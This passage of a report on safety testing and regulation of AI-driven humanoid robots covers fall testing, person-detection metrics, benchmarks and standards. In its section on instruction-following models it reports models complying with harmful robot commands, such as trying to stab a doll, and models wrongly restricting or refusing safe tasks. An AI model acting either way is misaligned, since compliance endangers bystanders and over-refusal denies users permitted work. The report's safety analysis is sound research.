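A certificate applies to the robot as it was when inspected. DGUV reports that ISO 13849-1 now requires a functional safety plan that also covers later modifications and identifies who is responsible for them.

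The tests to repeat depend on what has changed. After replacing a contactor, a technician can trigger a stop, hold the new contactor closed and check that the controller blocks the restart. A robot with a new ankle motor should be tested with stops in several phases of its step, because a slightly weaker or slower motor may change how the robot catches itself. A heavier gripper changes the balance, stopping distance and contact force, so all three need to be measured again.

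Software updates are harder to test because developers may retrain a walking policy every few weeks. If that policy also carries out the stop, the count of successful trials restarts with each new version. Repeating 299 stops takes about ten hours, which is manageable, but repeating 30,000 for every update is probably impractical unless the manufacturer dedicates several robots to testing.

More of the evidence from earlier trials would still apply if developers used a separate fallback controller and left it unchanged. But a new walking policy might make the robot move faster or lean further forward, so the fallback controller could take over in states that those trials never covered. Testers would have to compare the new states with the old ones and repeat the trials for any that differ.

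## How are the learned parts tested?

An AI-driven humanoid usually has at least three learned parts: a walking policy, a network that detects people, and a model that turns instructions and camera images into actions. The walking policy fails when the robot loses its balance, and the detector fails when it misses a person. The instruction-following model can carry out an instruction correctly and still cause harm. Testers therefore need a different method for each part.

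### Walking policies in simulation

Developers can't know exactly how slippery a floor will be or how strong a worn motor still is, so they vary such conditions between simulated runs. A low percentage of runs with falls can still mean frequent falls. In *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026), a simulated humanoid followed varied speed commands in 1,024 runs of 30 seconds and fell in 21 of them, or 2.1%. Those runs add up to about 8.5 hours, so the robot fell roughly 2.5 times an hour. The commands included running, so ordinary work would probably cause fewer falls.

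The fall rate also depends on which problems the simulation includes. Meng and colleagues identified six main causes of falls in hardware experiments. Real falls usually have several causes at once, such as a slip during a control delay, so each of their 81,920 simulated runs included one to three of these causes. They used the runs to train SafeFall, but testers could build a test set the same way. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) also simulates broken parts, using 1,024 robots that lose motor power at random on the terrain they were trained on.

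Testers also need a fixed definition of failure. *CAP* (2026), which tests a humanoid that relies on a depth camera, counts a run as failed if the robot's body drops to within 0.3 m of the ground, tilts by more than 57 degrees or drifts more than 0.75 m sideways, or if time runs out. The first failure ends the run, so a robot that falls and gets up again cannot pass.

### Searching for rare falls

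Random runs are inefficient when falls are rare. Suppose a hard push occurs in one run in 10,000, and the robot falls in 20% of those runs and in no others. Testers would need about 50,000 runs to see one fall.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous condition common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. If testers include a hard push in half of the runs, the robot falls in one run in ten. Each fall then counts only as much as the push is rarer in reality than in the test:

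weight = real frequency / test frequency = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002,

estimated fall rate = 0.1 × 0.0002 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000.

A thousand runs now produce about 100 falls, while random testing would have needed five million runs to produce as many. But the estimated fall rate is accurate only if the assumed frequency of hard pushes is correct. If hard pushes really occur in one run in 1,000, the true fall rate is ten times higher than the estimate.

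Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to make the robot fall. Researchers developed it for a system that prevents aircraft collisions. A search program chooses the disturbances at each moment, such as a push, a bump in the floor or a sensor error. It gains points when the robot falls and loses points for disturbances that would be rare in reality. Over thousands of runs, it finds which combination of small, plausible disturbances topples the robot. To test a stop, the program can also choose when the stop command arrives. It may find, for example, that the robot falls if a heel slips just after the other foot has lifted.

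The search finds examples of falls that developers can study and fix, but it doesn't measure how often the robot falls. Neither method can find a fall caused by something missing from the simulation, such as a loose cable on the floor.

### A second simulator

A policy may learn to rely on errors in the simulator's physics. In *LoComposition* (2026), a four-legged robot's policy did this after the researchers removed the limits on its movements, moving the robot across the terrain in ways that would be unacceptable on the real one. Testing the policy in another simulator that calculates contact and friction differently can reveal this reliance. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), policies trained in one simulator had to make a robot walk for 1,000 seconds in another, with a new speed command every ten seconds.

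The second simulator should not be a neural network trained to predict the robot's movements, unless testers have checked it thoroughly. In the same study, a learned model predicted stable walking for a policy that failed catastrophically in the reference simulator. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found that improving a learned simulator's predictions may not help. When researchers retrained a learned simulator of a four-legged robot in small steps, all 18 retrained copies predicted the robot's next movements more accurately than the original. Yet after between 5 and 20 steps of retraining, policies trained inside the simulator no longer walked.

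### Trials on the real robot

Hardware trials are too few to measure a low fall rate, so their main use is to check the simulator. Testers can repeat the worst cases the search found, but should also repeat cases in which the simulated robot stayed up. If the real robot falls in one of those, the result is more informative, because it means the simulation is missing something.

Walking backwards is a good candidate for testing. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) reports that simulation and hardware differed most when Agility's Digit walked backwards. The robot's original policy failed outright, and policies that the researchers retrained in an adjusted simulator failed in the same way. A robot that backs away from an approaching person would depend on this movement.

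The same study explains why simulations of the fall itself are less reliable. Falls are chaotic, and training runs usually end when the robot loses its balance, so the policy gets little training on what happens next and the robot moves erratically. A simulator may correctly predict that a stop will end in a fall but be wrong about where the robot will land.

### Detecting people

Developers of image-recognition software often report accuracy per image, which says little about safety. Suppose that a camera takes ten images a second and the detector misses a person in 1% of them. If the misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be

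0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰,

so the robot would practically never overlook someone for a whole second. But consecutive images are nearly identical. If someone is crouching behind a crate with only a shoulder showing, the detector may miss that person in every image until the robot arrives.

Two detectors can therefore both be right in 99% of images and differ greatly in safety. One misses a random image in every hundred, which delays its reaction by a tenth of a second, enough time for a walking person to cover 16 cm. The other fails to detect one person in every hundred in any image.

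The relevant measure is misses per encounter. An encounter begins when a person comes close enough that the robot may have to react. It counts as a miss if the detector has not reported the person by the last moment at which the robot could still stop in time, even if the detector is correct in every later image.

An average miss rate over all encounters can hide a dangerous weakness. If 50 people in 10,000 encounters are crouching and the detector misses half of them but nobody else, its overall miss rate is only 0.25%. Testers should report the miss rate for each group separately, including people who are kneeling, lying on the floor, carrying a large box or standing in poor light. A robot that kneels when it stops must detect anyone lying where its knees will land.

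Staging enough encounters to demonstrate a low miss rate is hard. It takes about 300 encounters without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate in a group is below 1%. If a robot meets one person an hour, PL d would allow roughly one miss in a million encounters, and showing this would take about three million encounters without a miss. Simulated camera images, which NVIDIA offers for testing its warehouse system, make large numbers of encounters possible, but a detector may recognise simulated people more or less reliably than real ones.

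Recordings from real warehouses avoid that problem, but testers need an independent record of who was there. If they rely on the same images as the robot, they may also overlook a person behind a crate, and the robot's miss won't be counted. Radio tags on workers' vests could provide that record during a trial.

Neither Agility's nor NVIDIA's public description of the detector for Digit 5 gives its miss rate per encounter, which is the figure customers would need most before removing the fence.

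### Monitors for unfamiliar images

A detector is least reliable on images unlike those it was trained on. A monitor can score how unusual each image is and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The forklift in NVIDIA's example can then fall back on its onboard safeguards, but a humanoid without a second way of detecting people would have to stop.

Such a monitor also makes errors. At ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 36 false alarms an hour if the errors were independent. Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring several unusual images in a row, but the robot then continues for longer with a detector that may be failing.

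The monitor can also fail to flag a detector's mistake when the image looks familiar, as when a crate in a well-lit aisle hides a person. Suppose that a detector misses ten people in 10,000 encounters, five of them in unusual images, and that the monitor flags 90% of those unusual images in time. On average, it prevents 4.5 of the ten misses, and even a better monitor could prevent at most five.

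Engineers can test a monitor by gradually dimming the lights, smearing the lens or covering part of it while people walk past. The monitor has to raise the alarm before the detector begins to miss people. Starting with a completely black image makes the test too easy.

Other filters can cause more misses. NVIDIA's system passes on a detection only if it meets a high confidence threshold. This prevents needless stops but could discard a low-confidence detection of a half-hidden person, so testers should measure misses at the end of the chain, where the robot receives its stop command.

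### Models that follow instructions

A model that turns instructions into actions may do something dangerous while successfully completing its task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checked simulated robots for violations such as pressing too hard or disturbing nearby objects. Fifteen models succeeded in more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) found that between 12.5% and 37.5% of successful simulated runs were unsafe, depending on the model, and that more capable models were generally safer.

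Other benchmarks test whether a model understands danger. Google DeepMind released its first ASIMOV datasets, made up of questions about images and written scenarios, with *Gemini Robotics* (2025). *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, which draws on injury reports from US emergency departments. The benchmark also gives models limits such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and asks them to point to objects they may handle. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks for help when unsure.

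Several groups outside Google have since built their own tests. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested robots by giving them harmful instructions from the RoboHarm benchmark. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used computer-generated scenes to test whether models choose a safe response, explain the risk and propose a workable next step. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had models carry out tabletop tasks from the RoboRisk benchmark.

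| Benchmark | Physical robot? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV-2.0 | No | Models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of image tasks |
| ASIMOV-Agentic | Not stated in the announcement | No scores in the announcement |
| RoboHarm | Yes, two arms, as well as simulation | Models refused 18% of 612 physical trials with one type of control and 41% of 252 with another |
| EmbodiSafety | No | The best model was fully correct on 56.1% of single images and 61.5% of sequences |
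| RoboRisk | Yes, one arm for 13 tasks, plus 92 simulated tasks | Models caused or risked harm in 9% to 77% of runs without added safeguards |

The ASIMOV-2.0 scores are from September 2025, and models have improved since, but the newer results are hardly reassuring. Written tests in particular are a poor guide to how a model will behave when it controls a robot. The models in the RoboHarm study refused 73% of harmful requests in text but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused every request in text but none in the trials on the physical robot.

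Tests of the same model on a similar task can give conflicting results. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested six models on a two-armed robot with four unsafe instructions, 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra and three other models usually refused to stab a baby doll. No model refused more than 5% of the time on any other instruction, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. However, *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), citing RoboHarm, reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to stab the doll in 17 of 20 trials. The prompt or the available commands may explain the difference. The paper notes that the control program provided an exit only for goals the robot could not achieve, not for goals it should refuse. A test result therefore applies to the whole system, including the prompt and control program, rather than to the model alone.

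A model that refuses more tasks is not necessarily better. In Cui and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5, the top scorer, wrongly restricted 49% of the safe tasks shown in single images. Zhu and colleagues tested four models on a real robot in two tasks near a person, moving a cleaver around a hand and handing over a small knife. None of the models ever completed either task safely, and they often did not start.

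Zhu and colleagues also tested a safeguard, a separate model that checks the instruction, each proposed action, and each moment when the robot is about to open its gripper or pour something. With this safeguard, four of five models caused no harm in 13 physical tasks. Each model attempted each task only once, so that result is compatible with a harm rate of up to 21% on similar tasks. The safeguard does not check other dangerous moments within a long movement.

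Almost all of these tests check what the robot chooses to do, not whether it can stop in time. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), existing benchmarks do not measure the full delay between a hazard appearing and a physical robot responding. Most also use tabletop robot arms, which, unlike humanoids, cannot fall on people.

### What ISO/IEC TR 5469 asks for

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is an international technical report on AI in safety functions, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces unchanged. The report's guidance is not binding, and its first step is to identify the AI's role. The table's examples apply the report's levels to a humanoid.

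| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within a safety-related system | A person detector that triggers the stop |
| A2 | Is part of that system but cannot make its decisions | A program that reports a dirty lens |
| B1 | Helps to develop a function that can make decisions | A tool that generates stop logic |
| B2 | Helps in development, with no automated decisions | A program that searches for falls |
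| C | Is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | A walking policy whose stumbles trigger extra stops |
| D | Is separated so well that it cannot affect the safety function | A speech program that cannot move the robot |

The walking policy in the Siemens cell would probably be at level A1, because it carried out the stop. If a separate safety channel and fallback controller carried out the stop instead, the same policy could move to level C.

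The report then divides the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards fully cover Class I and partly cover Class II, where developers can fill the gap with additional methods, such as more extensive tests. No known methods are sufficient for Class III, so the report has no acceptable set of requirements for using it at levels A1 to C. Deep neural networks are likely to be in Class II or III, although the ordinary code that runs them can be in Class I.

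A network that detects adults in one well-lit warehouse has a better chance of getting into Class II than one that must detect anybody anywhere, because its developers can specify what it must detect and test it under those conditions. For every level except D, the report's example scheme permits learning only during development. If a robot kept learning at work, its behaviour would move away from what the testers had examined.

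ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow this report. Its parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period for a draft of the examples closed in April 2026. Like the report, the specification covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safeguards around an AI system, and AI used as a development tool. Agility Robotics, which contributes to the specification, wants developers to measure how well their AI performs, including how well they detect its failures, and to monitor the AI after release.

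### Can a learned part earn a safety rating?

Agility and NVIDIA plan to have learned person detection certified, and the case for doing so is reasonable. A laser scanner cannot tell a person from a pallet, so it either stops the robot for both or needs a fence. Its beam may also pass above someone lying on the floor. Even an imperfect learned detector could keep people safer than a scanner that workers disable because it stops the robot too often.

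Google DeepMind is more cautious about its own models. Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) reports that the company's model halted a humanoid when someone was near and resumed work once the area was clear. But Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits customers from using the robot models for safety-critical work. An earlier Google DeepMind page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, calls a similar feature "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The underlying objection is that being clever on average does not make a machine safe in the worst case, as Daniele Pucci, who runs the Italian humanoid maker Generative Bionics, says in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026).

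The numbers favour the cautious side for now. A detector that misses one person in 1,000, on a robot that meets one person an hour, would fail 1,000 times per million hours. Even PL a, the weakest level, allows only 100. (Performance levels were not designed for this kind of error, so the comparison is rough.)

Both sides could accept a learned detector that only adds protection. It could slow the robot when it detects someone at a distance, while a certified scanner stops the robot at close range. If the detector misses the person, the scanner still works as before, so the detector could count as level C. But if a designer shortens the scanner's range or mutes it because the detector is there, the detector performs part of the safety function and needs the evidence for level A1.

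There is no such easy compromise for balance, because no certified device can keep a humanoid on its feet. Developers can write the fallback controller by hand instead of using a learned policy, but they would still have to show by trials that it works. The case for exclusion is clearest for instruction-following models, because their refusals vary too much with the wording of the instruction and the control program, and a robot's limits on force, speed and area can work without these models.

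### Retesting after an update

An update to a learned part can improve average performance but introduce new failures. Suppose an old person detector missed ten people in a test of 10,000 encounters, and a new one misses six in the same test. If the old detector caught four of those six, the update has introduced four new misses that the totals alone don't show. Testers should therefore compare the two versions encounter by encounter and examine every new miss.

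The same method works for walking. *CAP* gives each policy identical camera noise, so differences in the results come from the policies. Testers should run each new version through every case in which an earlier one fell, but they must also start a new search for failures, because the old cases show only whether old weaknesses have returned.

Retraining can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples. The share of sequences it answered fully correctly rose from 13.1% to 27.4%, but the share of safe tasks it wrongly restricted also rose, from 47% to 72%. Replacing a model has similar effects even if the safeguards stay the same. With Zhu and colleagues' safeguard in simulation, GPT-6 Astra caused no harm, while GPT-6 Luna caused harm in 12.7% of runs. If a robot uses a model over the internet, its manufacturer needs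 a fixed version, or the supplier could suddenly replace the tested model.

Changes to the robot's body also call for retesting. *SHOES* (2026) describes a legged robot that was given shoes for difficult terrain. With the shoes on, its original policy had a fall rate of 55.4%, compared with 6.3% after retraining. In backwards walking on the real robot, the original policy reached half the commanded speed without shoes and a third with them.

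Before replacing an old detector with a new one, a company can run both on working robots without letting the new one control anything. If the two disagree in 50 of 10,000 encounters, people need to review only those 50. This finds many new errors with little review, but it doesn't find cases where both detectors miss a person, so the company still has to repeat the staged tests with someone crouching behind a crate.

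## Which standards and laws apply?

A manufacturer that has tested a humanoid's stop needs rules to judge the results against. Laws are binding but mostly state an outcome, such as that a power failure must not create a danger. Standards describe how to achieve that outcome. Committees of manufacturers, safety bodies and other experts write them by consensus, and following one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

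Standards committees classify robots by who is around them, so a humanoid used in a warehouse falls under different rules when it is used in a shop.

| Where the robot works | Binding | Voluntary | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory or warehouse | EU machinery law; the US employer's general duty to keep workers safe | ISO 10218; R15.08 in the US | A published international standard for robots that have to balance |
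| Shop, station or other public place | EU machinery law; the US general duty, which protects staff but not customers | ISO 13482 | Detailed requirements for balancing among untrained people |
| Home | EU machinery or electrical safety law; consumer product law | ISO 13482 | Agreed limits and tests for living with a humanoid |

China is preparing mandatory standards for humanoids.

### Factories and warehouses

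The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the cell around it, including tools, workpieces and safeguards. ISO published new editions of both in February 2025, replacing those from 2011.

IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the old edition required nearly all safety functions to reach PL d with a Category 3 circuit. Part 2 now gives each function its own default level. The protective stop, the enabling switch and the reduced-speed limit still need PL d, which means at most one dangerous failure per million hours. The emergency stop needs only PL c, which allows up to three dangerous failures in the same period. A designer can depart from a default only after a more thorough risk assessment.

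It may seem odd that the red button has the lower level. The reason is that it is a back-up, so people need it much less often. Take the earlier fleet of 10,000 robots, which run for 40 million hours a year and have a test every shift, so that a fault stays hidden for about four hours. Suppose that each robot needs its protective stop once in 100 hours and its emergency stop once in 10,000. At the limits of their levels, the two functions compare as follows:

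| | Dangerous failures a year | Failures that coincide with a need for the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop, PL d | 40 | 40 × 4 / 100 = 1.6 |
| Emergency stop, PL c | 120 | 120 × 4 / 10,000 ≈ 0.05 |

The emergency stop fails three times as often but lets people down far less.

This reasoning does not hold when the button is the main safeguard, as on the third-generation Digit. If people needed the button once every 100 hours, the last figure would rise to 4.8 a year, so a designer of such a robot should not accept the default.

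The new edition also requires a safety function for normal stops, such as at the end of a shift. The robot must stop safely, without dropping its load. IBF Solutions says this should keep staff from using the emergency stop for everyday stops, which would be especially useful on a humanoid.

Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. Class 1 is for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, and their controls usually need only PL b. Class 2 is for all others. A full-size humanoid should be in Class 2 even if its arms are weak, because it can hurt someone just by falling.

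Part 2 now also includes most of the rules on contact between people and robots from ISO/TS 15066. ISO (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" there because only a complete application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that is harmless with a foam gripper is dangerous with a knife. The same objection applies to calling a humanoid "cooperatively safe", since its safety depends on the speed, the load and the floor. ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* quotes Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, using that phrase in a 2025 talk. She also acknowledged that no humanoid was then certified to work outside a protected area.

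### Robots that have to balance

ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around. The British standards body BSI has published a proposal for a new standard, *ISO/NP 25785-1*, which explains why other standards do not fill this gap. ISO 3691-4, for driverless trucks, excludes robots that have to balance, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial workplaces.

ISO 25785-1 would cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It would apply whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. This first part deals with the robot itself. A second part, on fitting such robots into a workplace, is to follow.

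The draft excludes robots in non-industrial environments, robots that people ride or wear, and robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. The last exclusion may matter for humanoids, because their current applications often need a person to control the robot remotely, according to *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a press release from the International Federation of Robotics. Even when an operator steers a humanoid, software still has to keep it upright, and it can fall on a bystander just as an autonomous one can.

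In mid-2026 the document was a committee draft, open to comments from the committee's members. Once the committee reaches consensus, the text becomes a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote (ISO monthly update, 2026). A final draft then needs the same majority. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), from a component maker that takes part in the work, gives a three-year timetable starting in July 2025. If the committee keeps to it, the standard will appear around the middle of 2028.

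A European version is under way in parallel. DIN, the German standards body, lists the project as *prEN ISO 25785*, with a start date of January 2026. Manufacturers get the full legal benefit of a standard in the EU only if it has a European version and the European Commission has listed that version.

In the US, the R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots. An early description of its scope, IFR's *New U.S. Standard Sets the Bar for Industrial Mobile Robot Safety*, includes legged robots if public access is restricted and the people who meet the robot can be trained. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that the third and last part, on the duties of companies that use the robots, came out in 2026. But the first part, for manufacturers, is technically unchanged since 2020, according to ANSI, the US standards institute.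 Few companies were using humanoids in warehouses then. A separate US technical report, R15.108, covers robots that balance actively. It gives guidance but sets no requirements, so a customer who wants its advice followed has to put that in the contract.

Part of the difficulty is that a committee cannot set a limit on falling until there is an agreed way to measure it. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International calls stability the number one safety concern for humanoids. He proposes that ASTM, IEEE and the US measurement institute NIST define how to measure it, while ISO and ANSI specify how a robot should behave when it loses its balance. This division of labour is sensible, but ISO and ANSI will depend on the measurement methods the other three define.

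### Public places and homes

A humanoid that serves customers in a shop is outside the scope of ISO 10218, ISO 25785-1 and R15.08, which are written for places the public does not enter. The closest standard is ISO 13482. The edition in force (ISO, 2014) covers personal care robots that travel no faster than 20 km/h, and excludes toys, industrial robots and medical devices. In June 2026, ISO listed a revision as a final draft awaiting formal approval. The revision covers service robots in personal and commercial use, and adds information on functional safety.

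In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean research institute, argues that the revision will not be enough for homes. He points out that people and robots constantly change each other's behaviour. For example, an elderly woman may step aside when a humanoid approaches and lose her balance without the robot touching her. The revision acknowledges such hazards, but Lee objects that it sets no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for them.

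The complaint about enforcement is a little unfair, since no voluntary standard is enforceable on its own. ISO has published test methods for ISO 13482 in a separate technical report, but they are only guidance. The rest of the criticism is harder to answer, because a manufacturer can list "person startled by the robot" in its risk assessment, give a warning light as the remedy, and never have to show that the light works for someone with poor eyesight.

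Most factory safeguards are also impractical in homes. A kitchen has no room for a separation distance of two or three metres, and visiting children aren't trained to stay behind a line. Lee adds that older people, often the intended users, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard. The committee may therefore take little account of their gait and reactions when it decides what is normal.

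Researchers are also slow to fill the gap in standards. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards. ISO is working on common safety requirements for service and industrial robots, ISO 25874, but still lists them as a working draft, the stage before a committee draft.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

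The EU has the most detailed binding rules. Its Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, with no transition period (Hansato's guide for importers, *EU Machinery Regulation 2027*, 2026). Both laws cover machines in factories and public places, and many machines in homes. Some household appliances come under the EU's electrical safety rules instead, so the maker of a home humanoid first has to establish which law applies to it.

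Several of the Regulation's requirements are difficult for humanoids to meet. A machine must be stable enough not to overturn or fall, and an interruption of its power supply must not lead to a dangerous situation. Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine remotely or move it to a safe position. A humanoid that collapses when its battery fails is unlikely to meet the first two requirements without other safeguards. However, a manufacturer that cannot remove a hazard through design may protect people from it instead, so a humanoid behind a fence can comply.

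The Regulation gives no stopping times or reliability figures, so manufacturers take these from standards. If a machine follows a standard that the Commission has listed as "harmonised", authorities assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence otherwise. This is called a "presumption of conformity".

The Commission listed the new ISO 10218 under the old Directive on 7 September 2026, after a delay that IBF Solutions attributes to an unresolved copyright question. The Directive ceases to apply four and a half months after that date, so the Commission must also list the standard under the Regulation for the presumption of conformity to continue. Where no harmonised standard exists, a manufacturer must still assess the risks using current technical standards. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to consider the state of science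 and technology too, to avoid liability. For a humanoid, that would include the published research on stopping and falling.

The Regulation lets most manufacturers assess their own machines, but an outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". If a complete machine has a safety system of this kind built in, the outside body must assess that system but need not assess the rest of the machine.

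The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Most developers train a person detector, then freeze it before the robot leaves the factory. On a narrow reading, a frozen detector no longer evolves, so the manufacturer could assess it without outside help. On a broad reading, it still counts as self-evolving because machine learning produced its behaviour. The broad reading makes more sense for safety, because a frozen detector can miss a crouching person just as easily as one that is still learning.

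Self-evolving control systems must also stay within the machine's defined task and movement space. Their safety-related decisions must be recorded, and the manufacturer must make this recording possible. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. A safety channel with fixed limits could keep the machine within its movement space.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act imposes further duties on high-risk AI. Lawmakers originally intended these to apply directly to AI safety components in machinery, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, changed this. It delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in many regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

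The amendment also moved the Machinery Regulation to a different section of the Act's annex, so the high-risk duties no longer apply to machines directly. The Commission must instead write them into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Eurogip, a French workplace safety body, explains that a manufacturer should then need one conformity assessment instead of two.

A summary for the Northern Ireland Assembly lists what the Commission must carry over, including risk management, rules on training data, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the relevant requirements.

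The transfer also includes the Act's article on human oversight, which contains the clearest stop requirement in any of these laws. The person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This is easy for most software, but for a humanoid the law would also cover the robot's state after it stops, and the Commission would have to decide whether standing in balance is safe enough.

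The same article requires two people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. The requirement covers only these systems, and no comparable rule applies before a robot lifts a patient.

The Machinery Regulation will apply without these additions from January 2027 until the Commission acts, which could take until August 2028. Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation object to this in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026). They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. They are right that the Regulation has no equivalent to the Act's rules on training data. But it does require a record of safety-related decisions if the AI counts as "self-evolving", so whether their forklift needs one depends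 on how that undefined term is interpreted.

### The United States

US law puts the main duty on employers. Under the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, they must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, has no specific standard for robots, so it relies on this clause and on general rules for machines.

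One of those general rules requires technicians to isolate a machine's energy supply and release or restrain any stored energy before repairing it. A standing humanoid has stored energy that a fall would release, so disconnecting the battery is not enough.

To penalise an employer under the general duty clause, OSHA has to show that the hazard was recognised and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. A published standard helps to prove both, even though it is voluntary. Once ISO 25785-1 is published, an employer would struggle to argue that falls by humanoids were not a recognised hazard or that nothing feasible could be done to reduce the risk.

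The clause does not require a manufacturer to have a robot checked before selling it, and it does not protect customers in a shop. For home robots, companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial risk of injury, and the commission can seek a recall. These reports and recalls generally happen after a product has reached people's homes.

### China

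China is writing rules specifically for humanoids. In August 2026, the industry ministry proposed developing at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including standards for safety and testing, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December, it put forward plans for nine mandatory standards, covering electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording, management of the whole machine, and ethics. The public had one week to comment.

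The off switch in the ethics standard made headlines, including Stan's *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (2026). The switch would turn off the robot's emotional mode, which simulates feelings towards the user. It is not an emergency stop, and a robot could keep walking after someone pressed it. If a physical stop becomes mandatory, the requirement is more likely to appear in the standards on mechanical and electrical safety.

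The ethics guidelines that the science ministry issued on 30 November come closest to a stop requirement. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), developers should provide for manual intervention and for handing over control, so that people can suspend, adjust or terminate what the robot is doing. That wording allows the exit movements described earlier, but it is only a principle for research and development. An engineer would still need to know how quickly and reliably the robot must stop, and in what position.

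### What conformity proves

A CE mark on a machine means that the manufacturer declares that it complies with EU law. For most machines, no outside body has checked this. Even when one has, conformity with a standard covers only the hazards that the standard addresses. A manufacturer could truthfully declare that a humanoid's arms and emergency stop meet ISO 10218 even if the robot falls over easily.

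The stop might even make matters worse. A red button that cuts the power at PL d is more reliable than the default level for an emergency stop requires, but a walking robot falls when its power is cut.

Conformity to a standard is still useful because it shows that somebody has worked through a list of known hazards, calculated failure rates and tested for faults. It does not show a robot's accident rate. A robot that does not conform is not necessarily dangerous, since its manufacturer may meet the law in another way, but the manufacturer then has to justify every choice itself.

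### Consensus standards or binding rules?

Industry prefers to have experts work out the details by consensus. The experts know the machines, and with one international standard, a manufacturer doesn't have to design a different robot for each country. Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots, who led the ISO group that revised ISO 10218, argues in Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* that robotics needs standards that keep pace with automation. Humanoids are a good argument against detailed laws. Cutting the power at once is sound advice for many machines, but a law requiring every emergency stop to do so would make humanoids fall.

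Standards have a poor record of keeping pace, however. ISO 10218 went fourteen years without a new edition, and ISO 13482 went at least twelve. The IFR counts about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025, and the first international standard for robots that balance is due roughly three years after that.

Ståhl and Romani argue for binding rules because a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. A company that skips a voluntary standard can also undercut one that pays for the extra sensors and tests. A warehouse worker who wants to know what protection to expect is unlikely to buy a standard such as Part 2 of ISO 10218, which runs to more than 250 pages. Prices for the new edition start at $244, according to Control Design.

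The EU combines the two approaches by setting the outcome in law and the method in standards. This works well for light curtains because engineers agreed on the method long ago. The law also sets the outcome for a humanoid's stop, but the method does not exist yet. Meanwhile, regulators could require manufacturers to publish how long their robots take to stop, how far they travel while stopping and how often they fall. This would give ISO's committee figures for setting limits without dictating a design.

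## What do accident records show?

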